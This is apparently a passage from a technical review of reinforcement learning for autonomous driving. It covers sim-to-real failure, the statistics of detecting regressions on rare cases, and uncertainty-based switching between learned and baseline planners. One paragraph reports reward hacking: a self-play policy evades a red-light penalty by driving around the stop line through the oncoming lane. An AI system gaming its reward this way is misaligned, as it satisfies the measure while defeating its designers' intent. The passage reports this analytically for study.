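End-to-end models are harder to improve this way. As *OPTED* explains, reinforcement learning needs many practice steps, and each one requires the simulator to render new camera images. The paper's method avoids much of this rendering by using a teacher that needs no images. The end-to-end model drives, the teacher labels the situations the model gets into, and the model learns from those labels. This still trains the model on its own mistakes, but through imitation instead of a reward.

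*CLEAR* uses reinforcement learning only to correct the pretrained model's plan. The corrections shift the path left or right at a few fixed distances ahead and adjust the target speed. With no corrections, the car follows the original plan, so training begins close to the imitation policy's behaviour.

*Fine-tuning is Not Enough* trains imitation and reinforcement learning in two parallel branches so that their goals don't conflict. The combined system consistently outperformed existing fine-tuning methods and could correct poor decisions by human experts. Because this result compares training methods, it doesn't show that the system improved on its own imitation policy in every kind of scenario.

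### What a car on the road lacks

Three ingredients recur in these successes, but not every study uses all of them.

| Study | Compared with | Practice in simulation | Imitation term | Focus on hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imitation Is Not Enough* | Separately trained policies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Guillen-Perez | Same method, uniform sampling | No, fixed logs | Early in training | Yes |
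| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Previous best on each benchmark | Yes | No | Yes |
| Dagdanov and colleagues | Earlier versions of the policy | Yes | No | Yes |

For a car that learns from its own drives, it is easy to add an imitation term that penalises departures from human driving or from the starting policy. The software can also select difficult moments from the car's logs afterwards. However, the car cannot practise these moments repeatedly. It meets each encounter once and takes one action, so its logs don't show what the alternatives would have led to.

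Collecting enough hard cases would also take a long time. Waymo's 40,000 hardest segments were the top 1% of a set of four million, and the full set covers about 11,000 hours of driving. A single car would need 15 months of nonstop driving to record that much. A fleet could do it in days, but it would still record only one outcome for each encounter.

Safety-critical situations are rare in ordinary driving, and Zhang, Guo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, call it unethical to expose a self-driving vehicle to them so that it can learn. In their highway simulator, policies learned more from scenarios designed around a specific interaction, such as another car cutting in, than from free-flowing traffic. Policies trained on fewer variations of these scenarios drove less safely. A car's own log resembles free-flowing traffic and may contain only one variation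 of a dangerous encounter.

Developers can rebuild recorded encounters in a simulator and train the policy there, as DRARL does with disengagements. This allows as many attempts as they want, but the results are only as reliable as the simulated traffic.

### From the simulator to the road

Suppose, with invented figures, that a starting policy waits for large gaps and succeeds in 97% of turns, both in simulation and on the road. Simulated drivers always brake when someone pulls out in front of them, so training produces a policy that takes small gaps and succeeds in 99% of simulated turns. If one real driver in ten doesn't brake and a collision follows, the new policy succeeds in only 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 89% of turns on the road, eight points below the starting policy.

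A policy trained to maximise return in a simulator will tend to exploit situations where the simulator is too forgiving, a problem related to maximisation bias. More training in the same simulator does not correct the error, because every attempt produces the same inflated return.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found several problems with policies they trained by self-play on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, where they eventually want to use them on a real car. The simulator penalised a vehicle for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. One policy learned to avoid the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane. This is reward hacking, or collecting reward in a way the designers did not intend. This behaviour accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light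 violations they inspected in CARLA, a second simulator. Most of the others occurred because the two simulators had different rules for cars that had already crossed the line when the light changed.

The policy also relied on other vehicles to cooperate. In 63 test encounters between a car on a main road and one at a stop line on a side road, no cars collided, but the main-road car gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines from the policy changed who yielded in only one encounter. Two copies of the same policy can coordinate like this without following the traffic rules, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

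*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested this dependence on familiar traffic. It evaluated self-play policies at intervals over 100 billion training steps, both among copies of the policy and among IDM vehicles. More training did not close the gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic. The paper describes as an effective remedy Gigaflow's approach of varying the rewards between vehicles, so that some drive cautiously and others aggressively, and the policy has to cope with both.

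Varying the simulator's physics can help as well. In early experiments by Sisask and colleagues, vehicles took sharp curves at speeds that no real car could manage, so the researchers added limits on tyre grip. They also varied each vehicle's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, and the policy did not receive these values as input. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently. Even with it, the policy with the higher route completion had a driving score of 29 on one set of CARLA routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. The researchers consider their policy's collision rate too high for real traffic. Training also assumed perfect detection of every road user in range.

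Gigaflow's results on three outside benchmarks are strong evidence that its policy does not depend on the quirks of one simulator. But the benchmarks are simulations too, and testing in a second simulator can only reveal errors that the two simulators don't share. If neither includes a driver looking at a phone, a policy that relies on other drivers to brake can pass both tests.

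## Detecting that an update is worse on rare cases

The most direct way to compare two versions of a driving policy is to put both on the road and count their failures. This doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator, but failures in rare cases accumulate too slowly for a useful comparison.

Suppose the old version fails in 1% of its encounters with some rare case and the new version in 2%. After a hundred encounters each, the expected totals are one failure and two, and there is still about a 40% chance that the new version has failed no more often than the old one. For a reliable comparison, each version needs about

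n = (z_α + z_β)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

encounters, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The value z_α depends on the significance level, which is the chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The value z_β depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. At 5% significance and 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, so n = 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300. The distances in the table assume that the case occurs once per 1,000 km.

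| Failure rate, old version | Failure rate, new version | Encounters per version | Distance per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 20 | 20,000 km |
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 200,000 km |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 2.3 million km |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 23.5 million km |

The drop in the earlier example, from 80% to 40% success in rare cases, shows up after about 20 encounters. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% is much harder and takes about 2,300 encounters with each version. A thousand cars that each drive 200 km a day would need 12 days per version if the case occurs once per 1,000 km, but 32 years if it occurs once per million km. The comparison also reduces safety, because the new version fails about 46 times in 2,300 encounters instead of 23.

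Developers rarely know in advance which kind of case has got worse. If they monitor 100 kinds at 5% significance, an update that changes nothing sets off about five false alarms. Testing each kind at 0.05% keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, but raises the number of encounters needed from 2,300 to about 5,500.

### The rule of three

If a policy has had no failures in *n* encounters, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because the probability that a policy with failure rate *p* has no failures in *n* encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

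A hundred encounters without a failure therefore show only that the failure rate is below 3%, so it could still be 1% or 2%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 300 encounters without a failure. But a policy that fails exactly 1% of the time, like the old version in the example, has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a failure, so a developer who requires zero failures would reject almost every update that is only as good as the old version.

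### The mileage problem

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Their benchmark was the 2013 record of human drivers in the United States, which included 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

| To show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
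| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million mile figure comes from the rule of three. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far and about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles.

These figures hold only if the human rate is known exactly. Kalra and Paddock point out that comparing two uncertain rates takes even more driving, and when two policy versions are compared, both rates are usually uncertain. With their settings, distinguishing a version that causes 0.87 deaths per 100 million miles from one that causes 1.09 would take about 25 billion miles of driving for each version.

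Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, rejected the conclusion that validation takes billions of miles. He calculated that millions are typically enough to validate a "Vision Zero" target for fatal crashes, although Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes, would need 1.9 billion. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the target, because a rate close to zero is far from the human rate and large differences take less data to detect. Two versions of one policy usually differ much less, so this is little help in checking an update.

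Other researchers have asked how much driving adds to the confidence that developers already have. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a system-safety mailing list, considers this approach more realistic because anyone building a car takes precautions that justify some confidence in advance. The researchers' later work allows for changes to the car or its use, but strong claims remain hard to prove. For example, developers might be 90% sure that an update has left a failure rate at 1%, with a 10% chance that it has raised the rate. If the higher rate is 10%, 50 encounters without a failure reduce that chance to 0.1%. If the higher rate is 2%, the chance only falls to 6%.

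### Running both versions on the same cases

In a paired test, developers run the old and new versions on the same cases and compare the results one by one. They can fill the set with rare cases instead of waiting for them on the road. A recording alone is not enough once the new version acts differently from the recorded car, so the test also needs a simulator. (Off-policy evaluation, a statistical alternative, comes up in a later section.)

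Only cases whose result changes between the two versions help show which is better. If neither is better, a changed case is equally likely to have gone from pass to fail or from fail to pass. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then be. If six cases change and all go from pass to fail, that probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%, which is enough evidence at the 5% level. With five, it is about 6%, which is not enough.

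Pairing helps more when the two versions fail on many of the same cases. Suppose the failure rate again rises from 1% to 2%. If the new version fails every case that the old one failed and an equal number of new ones, about 800 cases are enough. If the two versions' failures are unrelated, the test still needs about 2,300 cases, so pairing doesn't reduce the number.

The case-by-case results also reveal changes that an average conceals. In this invented example, both updates leave the pass rate at 95%:

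| Result in 1,000 cases | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions pass | 948 | 900 |
| Pass to fail | 2 | 50 |
| Fail to pass | 2 | 50 |
| Both versions fail | 48 | 0 |

Update B has fixed every known failure but introduced 50 new ones. McNemar's test detects no difference between the versions because the new failures balance the fixed ones. A developer still has to look at the 50 new failures, which might all involve cyclists.

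### Negative flips in practice

Research on negative flips began with image classifiers, where they are common even without new data. *Positive-Congruent Training* reports on two training runs of the same classifier on the same images. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, but on 6.44% of the images, the first model was right and the second was wrong. These images tended to have high estimated uncertainty, but the tendency was too weak to identify them in advance. Adding a training term that kept the second model's outputs close to the first's reduced the flips to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly to 30.47%. The term gave six times as much weight to images that the first model had classified correctly as to the others.

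A net gain can also hide such flips in a planner. *DriveAnchor* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a planner with a reward for avoiding static obstacles and road edges, using an update inspired by reinforcement learning. In 21,082 closed-loop cases, where the planner controls the car throughout, the fine-tuned planner had a net gain of 215 passes. That could mean 215 repaired cases and no new failures, or 1,215 repaired cases and 1,000 new failures.

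*ContinualDrive* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) updated two planners in seven stages, each with recordings of a different group of scenarios. The updates used imitation, so the results show what to measure but not what reinforcement learning does. One planner originally passed 32 of 56 test scenarios. Across 12 updated versions of it, 146 results went from pass to fail and 56 went from fail to pass. *ContinualDrive* also compared each version's results just after it had learned a group with its results at the end of training. Of 576 results, 116 had gone from pass to fail and 117 from fail to pass, so the number of passes rose by one even though 40% of the individual results changed.

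Some flips are due to chance. If a policy passes each of 1,000 cases 90% of the time, two runs of that policy produce about 90 negative flips. In *ContinualDrive*, two versions trained the same way from different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. Developers therefore need to know how many flips occur without an update before they can interpret the number after one. Running each case several times with the policies from before and after the update also helps distinguish a real loss from an unlucky run.

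Changes to the testing software can cause flips too. In *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026) left a video model unchanged and revised only the program that tested it. After one revision, the results of 214 of the 506 tests changed, 114 of them for the worse. The number of correct answers fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points because more tests ended without a clear result and the calculation excluded them. A driving test that excludes runs in which the simulator crashes could mislead in the same way.

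Testing on a small set of cases can miss a real decline. Li and colleagues estimate that their 56 scenarios could reliably detect only changes of at least about 0.14 to 0.17 on a driving score from 0 to 1. One updated version of the second planner, trained on both new examples and stored ones from earlier stages, showed no detectable change on this set, but on 630 scenarios it scored 0.820, compared with 0.851 for the original. Even 630 scenarios may include only a few examples of any one rare case.

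### What a fixed set of cases misses

A fixed test set cannot include situations that nobody has recorded or imagined. By the rule of three, a situation that never appears in a million kilometres of logs could still occur up to three times per million kilometres. At that rate, a fleet of a thousand cars, each driving 200 km a day, would meet it about four times a week.

Li and colleagues used high-speed driving only for testing, not for updates. Training on stored examples limited the second planner's forgetting in the trained groups to about 0.3 metres, measured by the distance between its planned path and the human driver's. In high-speed driving, however, this distance rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres. More than half of the increase came with the first update, and a switch from averaged to raw network weights may explain part of it. Testing only on the trained groups would not have revealed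 the worse performance at high speed.

The result also depends on how simulated road users behave. In *ContinualDrive*, one update lowered the first planner's score by 0.150 when other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, but by only 0.057 when they reacted to the car. Replayed vehicles can hit a car that brakes earlier than the original did, while reactive ones may make the test too easy. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) notes that the simulator HUGSIM inserts only cars and ignores driving direction, so using the oncoming lane is not penalized. An update that taught a policy to do this would therefore not lose points in HUGSIM for it.

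Some tests avoid simulating traffic by comparing the planned path with the human driver's, without letting the planner drive. By this measure, 6 of the 12 updated versions of the first planner in *ContinualDrive* were better than the original. When the planner controlled the car, all 12 scored lower than the original.

A large set of tests may provide less information than its size suggests. HUGSIM's scenarios are variants of a limited set of scenes, so their results are not independent. Suppose a test set has 20 scenes with 20 variants each, and results within a scene have a correlation of 0.5. The 400 tests then provide about as much information as 400 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 38 independent tests.

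Developers can also overfit to the set without training on it, by using it to choose between policies. If 20 candidates each have a true pass rate of 90%, and their results on 100 cases vary independently, the best result will average about 95%. This is the same maximisation bias, now in the choice of policy. A second set gives an unbiased result for the chosen policy, as long as developers don't use that set to choose as well.

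Varying the cases makes them harder to memorise. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) turns one discovered failure into a family of variants and checks that they share its root cause. After an update, engineers rerun the family to see whether the problem has disappeared, weakened or persisted. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) extends the idea of negative flips to losses of robustness. In driving, a new version might still pass a recorded case but fail a slight variation of it.

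Larger test sets take longer to run. In an example from *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), the 224 test cases for two driver-assistance functions take 59 hours to simulate. Five possible updates create 11 new software combinations, so testing them all would take about 650 hours. In conventional software, engineers can save time by retesting only what a change affects. According to *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), this doesn't work in autonomous systems because the effects of a change do not stay local. For example, when a policy network uses the same weights in many situations, an update meant for one situation can change how the car drives in others.

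### Making rare failures more frequent

Estimating a failure probability *p* by random simulation with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/*p* drives, or ten million if one drive in 100,000 ends in failure. Rare-event methods reduce the number of drives needed by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they occur. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) uses them to estimate, for example, the probability that the time to collision falls below a safe limit in normal traffic.

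Importance sampling draws each simulated drive xᵢ from an altered distribution P* and corrects for the change afterwards:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ failureᵢ · P(xᵢ) / P*(xᵢ)

where failureᵢ is 1 if the drive fails and 0 otherwise, and P is the real distribution. Suppose a cyclist runs a red light in one real drive in 10,000, and developers make this happen in half of 1,000 simulated drives. Each drive with a cyclist then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the car hits the cyclist in 100 of the 500 drives, the estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or two failures per 100,000 drives. Without the change, 1,000 drives would probably not have contained a single such cyclist.

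The estimate is accurate only if the assumed frequencies are. If cyclists actually run the light in one drive in 2,000, the true failure rate is five times higher than the estimate. This error doesn't change which of two versions does better in this one case, because it affects both equally. It matters when an update makes the car better at handling cyclists but worse at avoiding debris, because whether the update is an improvement overall then depends on how often each case occurs.

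*Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) states that the estimate is unbiased only if the altered distribution covers the same cases as the real one. If no simulated cyclist ever comes from the wrong direction, weighting cannot correct for that gap. Sampling designed around the old version's weaknesses may also work poorly for the new version. In the example, a drive without a cyclist has a weight of about 2, so a single failure in such a drive would multiply the estimate by about a hundred. Developers would then need many more ordinary drives to tell whether the failure was a fluke or a regression.

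Adaptive splitting, another rare-event method, estimates the probability of a failure in stages. It might estimate how often the car comes within five metres of a pedestrian, then how often those drives continue to within two metres, and finally how often those end in a collision. With five stages that each have a probability of 10%, the failure has a probability of one in 100,000, though no single stage is rare. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) found that this method worked better than random simulation and importance sampling on several traffic rules.

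Developers can also search for situations where a policy fails, without estimating how often they occur. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) altered recorded scenes so that another vehicle created a danger the car could avoid. A planner that reacts to traffic failed in 8% of the altered scenes, compared with 1% of the originals. But searching only for failures tends to produce increasingly unlikely traffic. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) argues that failures in conditions close to those the system has recently met often matter more in practice, because they are more likely to happen after deployment.

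How developers collect the cases can also bias the comparison. Suppose a policy fails at random in one run out of ten, and developers collect 100 cases in which it failed. If they rerun the same policy on them, it passes about 90, so an update that changed nothing would seem to have fixed most of the failures. A set made up only of the old version's failures, such as a collection of disengagements, also cannot reveal negative flips, because it contains no cases that the old version was recorded as passing.

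Searching only for the new version's failures creates the opposite bias. If two versions are equally good but fail in different places, the search mostly finds cases that the old version passes, and the update looks harmful. To avoid this, developers can search equally hard for both versions' failures, then rerun both versions on every case they find.

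## Using the learned policy only where its estimates can be trusted

Developers can use an updated policy in some cases and keep the old one in others. In the earlier example with 10,000 encounters, using the new policy in common cases and the old one in rare cases would keep the 100 extra successes and avoid the four extra failures. The main difficulty is recognizing which kind of case the car is in while it is driving.

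Several methods choose between the learned policy and a baseline policy at each decision. They compare the two policies' actions and use the learned policy's action only if the evidence for it is good enough. The next section covers statistical tests of a whole policy, which give one answer for all situations together.

### Confidence from recorded outcomes

An early example is confidence-aware reinforcement learning (CARL), a 2021 design by Cao and colleagues that led to DCARL. CARL calculates its confidence in the learned policy by applying the Lindeberg–Lévy theorem, the basic form of the central limit theorem, to data recorded during training. By this theorem, the average of *n* independent outcomes is roughly normally distributed around the true mean, so CARL can convert the typical error of a success rate into a confidence.

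Suppose the baseline is known to succeed 80% of the time in some situation. If the learned policy has succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts there, the theorem gives a confidence of about 73% that it is better. With 170 successes in 200 attempts, the success rate is the same but the confidence is 98%.

The approximation is unreliable when *n* is very small. After three successes in three attempts, the outcomes show no variation, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the calculated confidence is 100%. Any method that relies on the theorem needs a safeguard against this, because rare cases produce such small samples.

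In a simulated two-lane roundabout, CARL outperformed both the rule-based policy and the learned policy used alone. Combining two policies can work better than either one if they fail in different situations. For example, a rule-based policy might succeed 90% of the time in light traffic and 50% in heavy traffic, while a learned policy succeeds 70% of the time in light traffic and 80% in heavy traffic. If both kinds of traffic are equally common, the policies average 70% and 75%, but choosing the better one for each kind of traffic gives 85%.

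### Ten value networks and a vote

Zhou and colleagues developed uncertainty-bound reinforcement learning (UBRL) and tested it on the left turn. Unlike CARL, UBRL can replace the baseline's action even where the baseline performs adequately. The baseline is a rule-based planner that chooses from the same candidate paths as the learned policy. It predicts where other vehicles will be, for instance by projecting them straight ahead at a constant speed, and discards every path that would lead to a collision. It then picks the remaining path with the best balance of comfort, efficiency and closeness to the intended route, or brakes if none remain.

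Ten separate networks estimate the Q-values. Each recorded step has an 80% chance of entering a given network's training data, so every network learns from a slightly different selection. This is a form of the bootstrap, a statistical technique for measuring how much an estimate would change if the data were slightly different. The networks also start from different random weights, so their outputs differ if training has not yet fitted them well.

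For each action, the software counts how many of the ten networks rate it above the baseline's action. It proposes the action with the most votes, and the car takes that action only if three conditions hold:

- The average of the ten estimates is at least as high for the proposed action as for the baseline's action.
- The share of networks that vote for the proposed action is above a threshold.
- The networks have trained on both actions in this situation at least a minimum number of times.

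Suppose eight networks rate pulling out above waiting, and the average ratings are 0.74 for pulling out and 0.70 for waiting. The vote threshold is 60%, and the minimum training count is 40. If the networks have trained on each action more than 100 times in this situation, the car pulls out. If they have trained on pulling out only 12 times, the car takes the baseline's action, and the software repeats the comparison a tenth of a second later.

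### What exact values would guarantee

UBRL also changes what the networks learn. Instead of assuming that the car takes the highest-rated action next, as ordinary deep Q-learning does, it uses the target

r + γ · Q(s′, b(s′))

where b(s′) is the baseline's action in the next state. Each network therefore estimates the return from taking an action once and letting the baseline drive from then on. The target contains no "max", so maximisation bias does not travel back from later states to earlier ones. The bias can still arise when the software picks the action with the most votes.

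With exact values, the car would depart from the baseline only for actions with an advantage of at least zero, so by the performance difference lemma it could not do worse than the baseline. The gains also add up, so if the baseline completes 70% of turns and departing from it at each of two decisions adds five percentage points, the combined policy completes 80%.

Estimation error breaks this guarantee. If the car overestimates the advantage of its chosen action by 0.01 at each of 50 decisions, its return can be up to 0.44 lower than the baseline's. The vote and the minimum count make large errors less likely, but neither limits their size. Zhou and colleagues write that UBRL "guarantees to outperform" the baseline, which is too strong a claim for a method that relies on estimates.

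Assuming that the baseline drives afterwards also has a drawback, because some manoeuvres help only if the car follows them through. In the example of the parked van, waiting succeeded 80% of the time, while edging forward and then creeping out succeeded 90% of the time. If the baseline would pull out immediately after the car edged forward, which succeeds only 50% of the time, UBRL values edging forward at 50% and the car keeps waiting. A second round of training could fix this by treating the combined policy as the new baseline. If that policy has learned to creep out from behind the van, the value of edging forward rises to 90%.

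### The left-turn test

Zhou and colleagues saved versions of the networks throughout training and measured success rates over 1,000 attempts at the turn. UBRL's success rate rose from 67.2% to 94.8% and was above the baseline at every stage, including the first 120,000 or so training steps, when the ordinary learned policy was still below it.

UBRL did better early on because it used the baseline while the networks were still learning from scratch. The experiment therefore does not show whether UBRL would help if a policy that could already drive got worse during fine-tuning, although the same comparison of actions could in principle detect the decline.

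With 1,000 attempts, the typical error is about 1.5 percentage points at a success rate of 67% and 0.7 points at 95%, so the overall rise is far too large to be chance. An early lead over the baseline of less than about four points would be less certain. The success rates also average over all the traffic at one junction, so they do not show how often UBRL succeeded in cases missing from its training.

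### How much the networks disagree

Three example cases show how the networks' disagreement changes with the amount of training. Q-values here lie between 0 and 1, and the last column is the square root of the variance.

| Times trained | Variance of the ten estimates | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 431 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 38 | 0.013 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.017 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation rises as training counts fall, as it should, but the differences are small. In a case that never occurred in training, it is less than twice as large as in a case with 431 counts and barely larger than in the case with 38. A variance calculated from ten values is also imprecise. If the values are normally distributed, its typical error is almost half its size, and two sets of ten estimates with the same underlying spread would differ by as much as the first and last rows about 8% of the time.

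UBRL uses a disagreement cut-off of 0.05 during training to determine when it has explored the baseline's action enough. That cut-off would not separate these three cases, because all three variances are below it and all three standard deviations are above it.

In another example, the learned policy was about to accelerate through the junction when the variance jumped from 0.007 to 0.028 within 0.2 seconds. UBRL braked almost to a standstill, avoided a possible collision with a turning vehicle, and went back to the learned action 0.4 seconds later. But the training count for the accelerating action was zero, so the minimum count alone would have ruled that action out.

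The tests of UBRL's settings also suggest that much of the benefit comes from the count. After 300,000 training steps, changing the vote threshold made little difference below 40%, and raising it further lowered the success rate because the car used good learned actions less often. Adding a minimum count improved performance, but a minimum above about 80 was too strict. A strict vote might be more useful earlier in training, when the learned policy is worse.

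*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) provides stronger evidence that disagreement can predict failure. It measures uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and checks how much the output varies. Across 113,000 simulated drives, vehicles failed in 1.01% of drives in the lowest-uncertainty tenth and 14.96% of drives in the highest-uncertainty tenth. After a simple adjustment fitted on training maps, the predicted failure probabilities on unseen maps were off by 1.4 percentage points on average.

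The uncertainty estimate is useful for finding difficult drives, but deciding when to switch to a baseline requires comparing how well each policy would drive. About 85% of the most uncertain drives still succeeded, and a baseline might have done worse on them. The unseen maps also came from the same simulation, so the result is weak evidence of how well the estimate would work in traffic that behaves differently.

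### Becoming more cautious instead of switching

In *Dynamically Conservative Self-Driving Planner for Long-Tail Cases*, Zhou and colleagues instead use an ensemble of networks to predict how other vehicles will move. The planner uses each network's predictions to simulate the outcomes of ten possible actions. It rates each action by its worst outcome across the networks and chooses the action with the best rating.

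For example, five networks might predict returns of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 for pulling out, and 0.5 each for braking. Pulling out has the higher average, 0.74, but the planner compares the lowest predictions, 0.2 and 0.5, and brakes. In a familiar situation, the five predictions for pulling out would be close together and the car would pull out. The planner therefore becomes more cautious as the predictions diverge, without a separate rule for rare cases.

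The test used 300 variations of a left turn in CARLA, some with plenty of training data and some with none. Each planner drove every variation 50 times. The "efficient" planner in the table takes the action with the highest expected return. The "conservative" planner avoids every place that another vehicle could physically reach.

| Planner | No collision, rare cases | Speed, rare cases | No collision, typical cases | Speed, typical cases |
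|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 93.97% | 4.56 m/s | 100% | 5.25 m/s |
| Conservative | 100% | 0.80 m/s | 100% | 2.85 m/s |
| Dynamically conservative | 100% | 1.57 m/s | 100% | 4.95 m/s |

The planner's own confidence estimates determined which cases counted as rare. All of the efficient planner's collisions occurred in the rare cases, which is good evidence that the estimates identified the dangerous ones. The exact figures need more caution, because the paper's overall averages imply shares of rare cases ranging from 30% to 89%, depending on the planner and the measure.

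The added safety slowed the car in rare cases to about a third of the efficient planner's speed. The planner often responded to risky cases by braking to a stop, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case planning can leave a car unable to move. They measure safety by the absence of collisions, whereas the UBRL test counted a stuck car as a failure. Replacing the efficient planner with this one would reduce both collisions and progress in rare cases, so whether the change is a regression depends on how the reward weighs the two.

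Using more networks also makes the car more cautious, because a larger ensemble is more likely to include one very pessimistic prediction. With two networks, the planner avoided collisions in 99.2% of drives at an average speed of 4.57 m/s. With five, it avoided all collisions at 3.95 m/s. With twenty, it was no safer and averaged only 3.19 m/s.

### Random priors

Ten networks can only reveal a lack of data if they disagree where data is missing. Hoel and colleagues encourage this disagreement by adding a fixed random network, called a prior, to each network that learns:

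Q_k(s, a) = f_k(s, a) + β · p_k(s, a)

Training changes only f_k. The prior p_k stays fixed, and β sets its weight. Where there is data, f_k learns to cancel out the random values of p_k, so the ten totals converge, but they stay apart where there is no data to train f_k to do this.

For each action, their highway agent divides the standard deviation of the ten Q-values by their average and rules out the action if the result is above 0.02. It takes the highest-rated action that remains, or brakes hard if none remain. Unlike UBRL, it does not check whether the fallback has a higher value.

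The agent was tested in situations unlike its training. In training, all the other vehicles had desired speeds between 15 and 35 m/s, but in one test a vehicle stood still on the highway 300 metres ahead. An ordinary deep Q-learning agent braked too late and crashed. The ensemble also rated maintaining speed highest, but its uncertainty rose above the limit as soon as the stopped vehicle came within the 200-metre sensor range, and the truck braked in time.

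In another test, a car approached from behind at 55 m/s in the next lane. The ordinary agent moved into its path and caused a collision. The ensemble's highest-rated action was also a lane change, but the uncertainty was just over 0.025, so the truck stayed in its lane until the car had passed. With a limit of 0.03, the truck might well have changed lanes. Oncoming vehicles were much easier to recognise as unfamiliar, with uncertainties above 0.2. These tests show that the method can work in a few chosen situations, but they do not measure how often it misses an unfamiliar one. Hoel and colleagues say that a real vehicle would probably need a separate safety layer underneath.

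### When the networks agree and are wrong

All ten networks can make the same mistake if they learn from the same lucky outcomes. In the example with five barely tested alternatives, an action that truly succeeds 70% of the time had a 34% chance of succeeding in all three trials. Resampling three successes never produces a failure. If the networks fit their data closely, all ten rate this action above a baseline that succeeds 90% of the time, and the vote is unanimous. The minimum count can prevent this error, but UBRL counts training repetitions rather than separate trials. If a network has trained on each of the three trials 30 times, the count is 90.

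Random priors help here only until training cancels them. After enough repeated training on the same three successes, the networks converge on a wrong value with high confidence.

A flaw in the simulator also misleads all the networks, even with plenty of data. In the earlier example of a simulator whose drivers always brake, thousands of simulated turns would produce a high count and nearly identical estimates. The software would then switch to the learned policy, even though it does worse on the road. The same happens when the state leaves out important information, such as whether the other driver is looking at the road.

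Disagreement among the networks therefore measures how well the training data determines their estimates. Road data could reveal that the simulator was wrong, but collecting enough of it for a rare case may take years.

### When the fallback is worse

Falling back on the baseline limits the damage only if the baseline can handle the situation. UBRL's planner predicts that other vehicles will move in a straight line, so it may misjudge one that suddenly turns. Hard braking is the right response to a stopped vehicle ahead, but it could cause a collision if a lorry is following closely. Zhou and colleagues assume that their dynamically conservative planner can avoid failure by driving cautiously enough, and they exclude cases in which an accident is unavoidable.

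UBRL also defaults to the baseline when the baseline's own action has too few training examples. The performance of both actions is then unknown. Choosing the baseline may be sensible if engineers have tested the rule-based planner elsewhere, but the networks provide no evidence for that choice.

A car's performance can also get worse without falling below the baseline. Suppose the current learned policy succeeds 90% of the time in a rare case, and the baseline succeeds 60% of the time. After an update, the networks disagree more about this case, so the software returns to the baseline. The success rate drops by 30 percentage points even though the switching rule worked as designed. To protect the current performance, as DCARL is also supposed to do, developers would have to use the previous policy as the baseline. The networks would then need enough data to estimate that policy's returns.

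### Setting the thresholds

People set the vote threshold and minimum count in UBRL by hand, as they do the uncertainty limit in the highway agent. Hoel and colleagues set that limit at 0.02 because the uncertainty of the chosen actions had settled near 0.01 in ordinary test drives. This is a reasonable way to detect unusual situations, but it does not show which level of uncertainty leads to accidents.

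Whether their limit rules out an action also depends on how the designers define the reward. Suppose an action has an average Q-value of 80 and a standard deviation of 2. Its uncertainty is 0.025, which is too high for the agent to allow it. If the designers add 0.5 to the reward at every step, the average can rise by as much as 50, which would lower the uncertainty to about 0.015. The agent would then allow the action, even though the networks disagree as much as before.

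A minimum count is harder to apply on more complicated roads. UBRL divides each number that describes a vehicle into ten intervals. If four numbers describe each vehicle, a car and three others have 10¹⁶ possible combinations, and 300,000 recorded frames can cover at most 300,000 of them. With more road users, almost every situation would have a count of zero, and the baseline would do nearly all the driving.

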